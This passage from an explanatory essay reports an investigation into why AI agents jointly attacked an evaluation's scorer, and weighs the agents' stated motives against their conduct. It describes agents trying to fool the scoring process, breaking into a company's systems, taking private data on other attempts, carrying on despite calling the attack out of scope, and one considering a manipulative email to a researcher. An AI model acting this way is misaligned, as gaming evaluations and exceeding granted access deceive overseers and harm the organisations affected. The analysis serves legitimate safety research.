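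They used AI systems to read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour, and to label the reasons each agent had expressed. An agent could express several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
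| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI analysis was limited to one main motive per agent, it classified about 60 per cent of the agents as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 per cent as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' attempts. The agents' statements alone could hardly show which motive was the main one, because nearly every agent expressed both interests. An agent might also have wanted records of other attempts to see how the scorer had treated them.

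The agents' conduct helps distinguish the two motives. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes, so they did not need to steal them. They kept looking because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. Some warned newcomers not to look at the code for their own task, in case seeing it disqualified them. An agent that only wanted the answer would have had no reason to avoid seeing it.

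Before the attack, the agents' joint work was mostly on ways to fool the scoring process. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to hope for a legitimate solution. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to tell the others more about the scoring. The agents later worked less on the attack when it revealed nothing useful about the scorer, though many had also stopped running by then.

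Wijk and colleagues conclude that understanding the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing answers, and the agents' conduct fits this reading better. The motive rested on a belief that OpenAI was checking how agents had obtained their codes. As far as the investigators could tell, that belief was false, and the agents would have earned a perfect score by submitting the codes.

### Comparing what agents wrote with what they did

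The condo buyer has one sentence from one model, while the investigators could compare many agents' statements, check them against what the agents did, and ask whether another motive would explain the same behavior.

This comparison matters most where agents' words and actions differed. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely limited what they did. One called the attack "outside intended scope", then wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and carried on. In another case, an agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data. A second agent objected that this would be manipulative, and the first seems to have dropped the idea. Both exchanges include an ethical concern, but it seems to have affected behaviour only in the second.

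Behavior can also reveal a motive that agents understate. Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, yet agents mostly shared what they found even when sharing didn't help with their own task. A wish to improve their own scores can't explain that. The investigators also found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, though they could not rule out clearer cases.

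Agreement among ninety-seven people who independently gave the same reason would be strong evidence. Agreement among these agents is weaker evidence because nearly all of them were copies of one model and may have shared a habit of explaining themselves in a certain way. They also read one another's messages, so a reason that one agent proposed could spread to the rest.

The investigators acknowledge serious limits to their work. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Some of the records were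 unreliable, and the investigators did not have time to check the motive labels in detail. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published account, and limited how much of the agents' reasoning the account could quote directly.

Nor did the inquiry include the intervention that would identify a cause. Researchers could still try one in a sealed environment with GPT-5.6 Sol, by telling half of the agents exactly how the scorer works. If the reading is right, then

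P(seeks outside information | do(agent knows the scoring)) < P(seeks outside information | do(agent doesn't know))

Agents that learned the scoring might also stop looking because cheating had become easier, so the experiment should use scoring rules that leave no easy way to cheat. The experiment would test only the model that made up a small minority of the attackers.

### What dismissing a motive costs

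Someone who has read about unfaithful explanations may decide to ignore all of them, but this can also lead to mistakes. For the best models that Mayne and colleagues tested, explanations corrected roughly a third of observers' wrong predictions, although another model's explanation could often have corrected them too. Explanations still helped when the researchers changed the observers, the prompt wording and the baseline for comparison.

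People can take an unhelpful explanation as a warning that the answer is wrong. When participants in Palod and colleagues' study did not find a chain of thought helpful, most of the answers were wrong. The participants accepted only 35.6 per cent of these answers, and 66.7 per cent of their judgements were correct.

Whether to believe a stated motive depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the motive names the real cause, L the loss from acting on it if it doesn't, and G the gain that a listener misses by ignoring it if it does. Then

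expected cost of believing = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of dismissing = p × G

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that light decided the model's choice. If she is about to buy, acting on a false motive might cost her $20,000 in repairs, while ignoring a true one might cost $1,000 in extra searching. Believing the explanation then has an expected cost of $8,000 and dismissing it $600, so she should not rely on it even though it is probably true. If she is only choosing which condos to visit, acting on a false motive might waste a $50 trip, while acting on a true one might save her $100. Believing the explanation then has an expected cost of $20 and dismissing it $60. In either case, she could test the explanation by changing the price in the listing and asking again, which would cost her almost nothing.

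The Hugging Face investigators could not rerun the attack, so they would have lost important evidence by ignoring what the agents wrote. The agents broke into a company's systems and took private data about other attempts, and those actions alone would have made it look as though they were stealing answers. A developer who thought so might have guarded the answers more closely, even though the agents could already produce the codes. The investigators learned about the check the agents feared mainly from what the agents wrote, and OpenAI was apparently not running that check.
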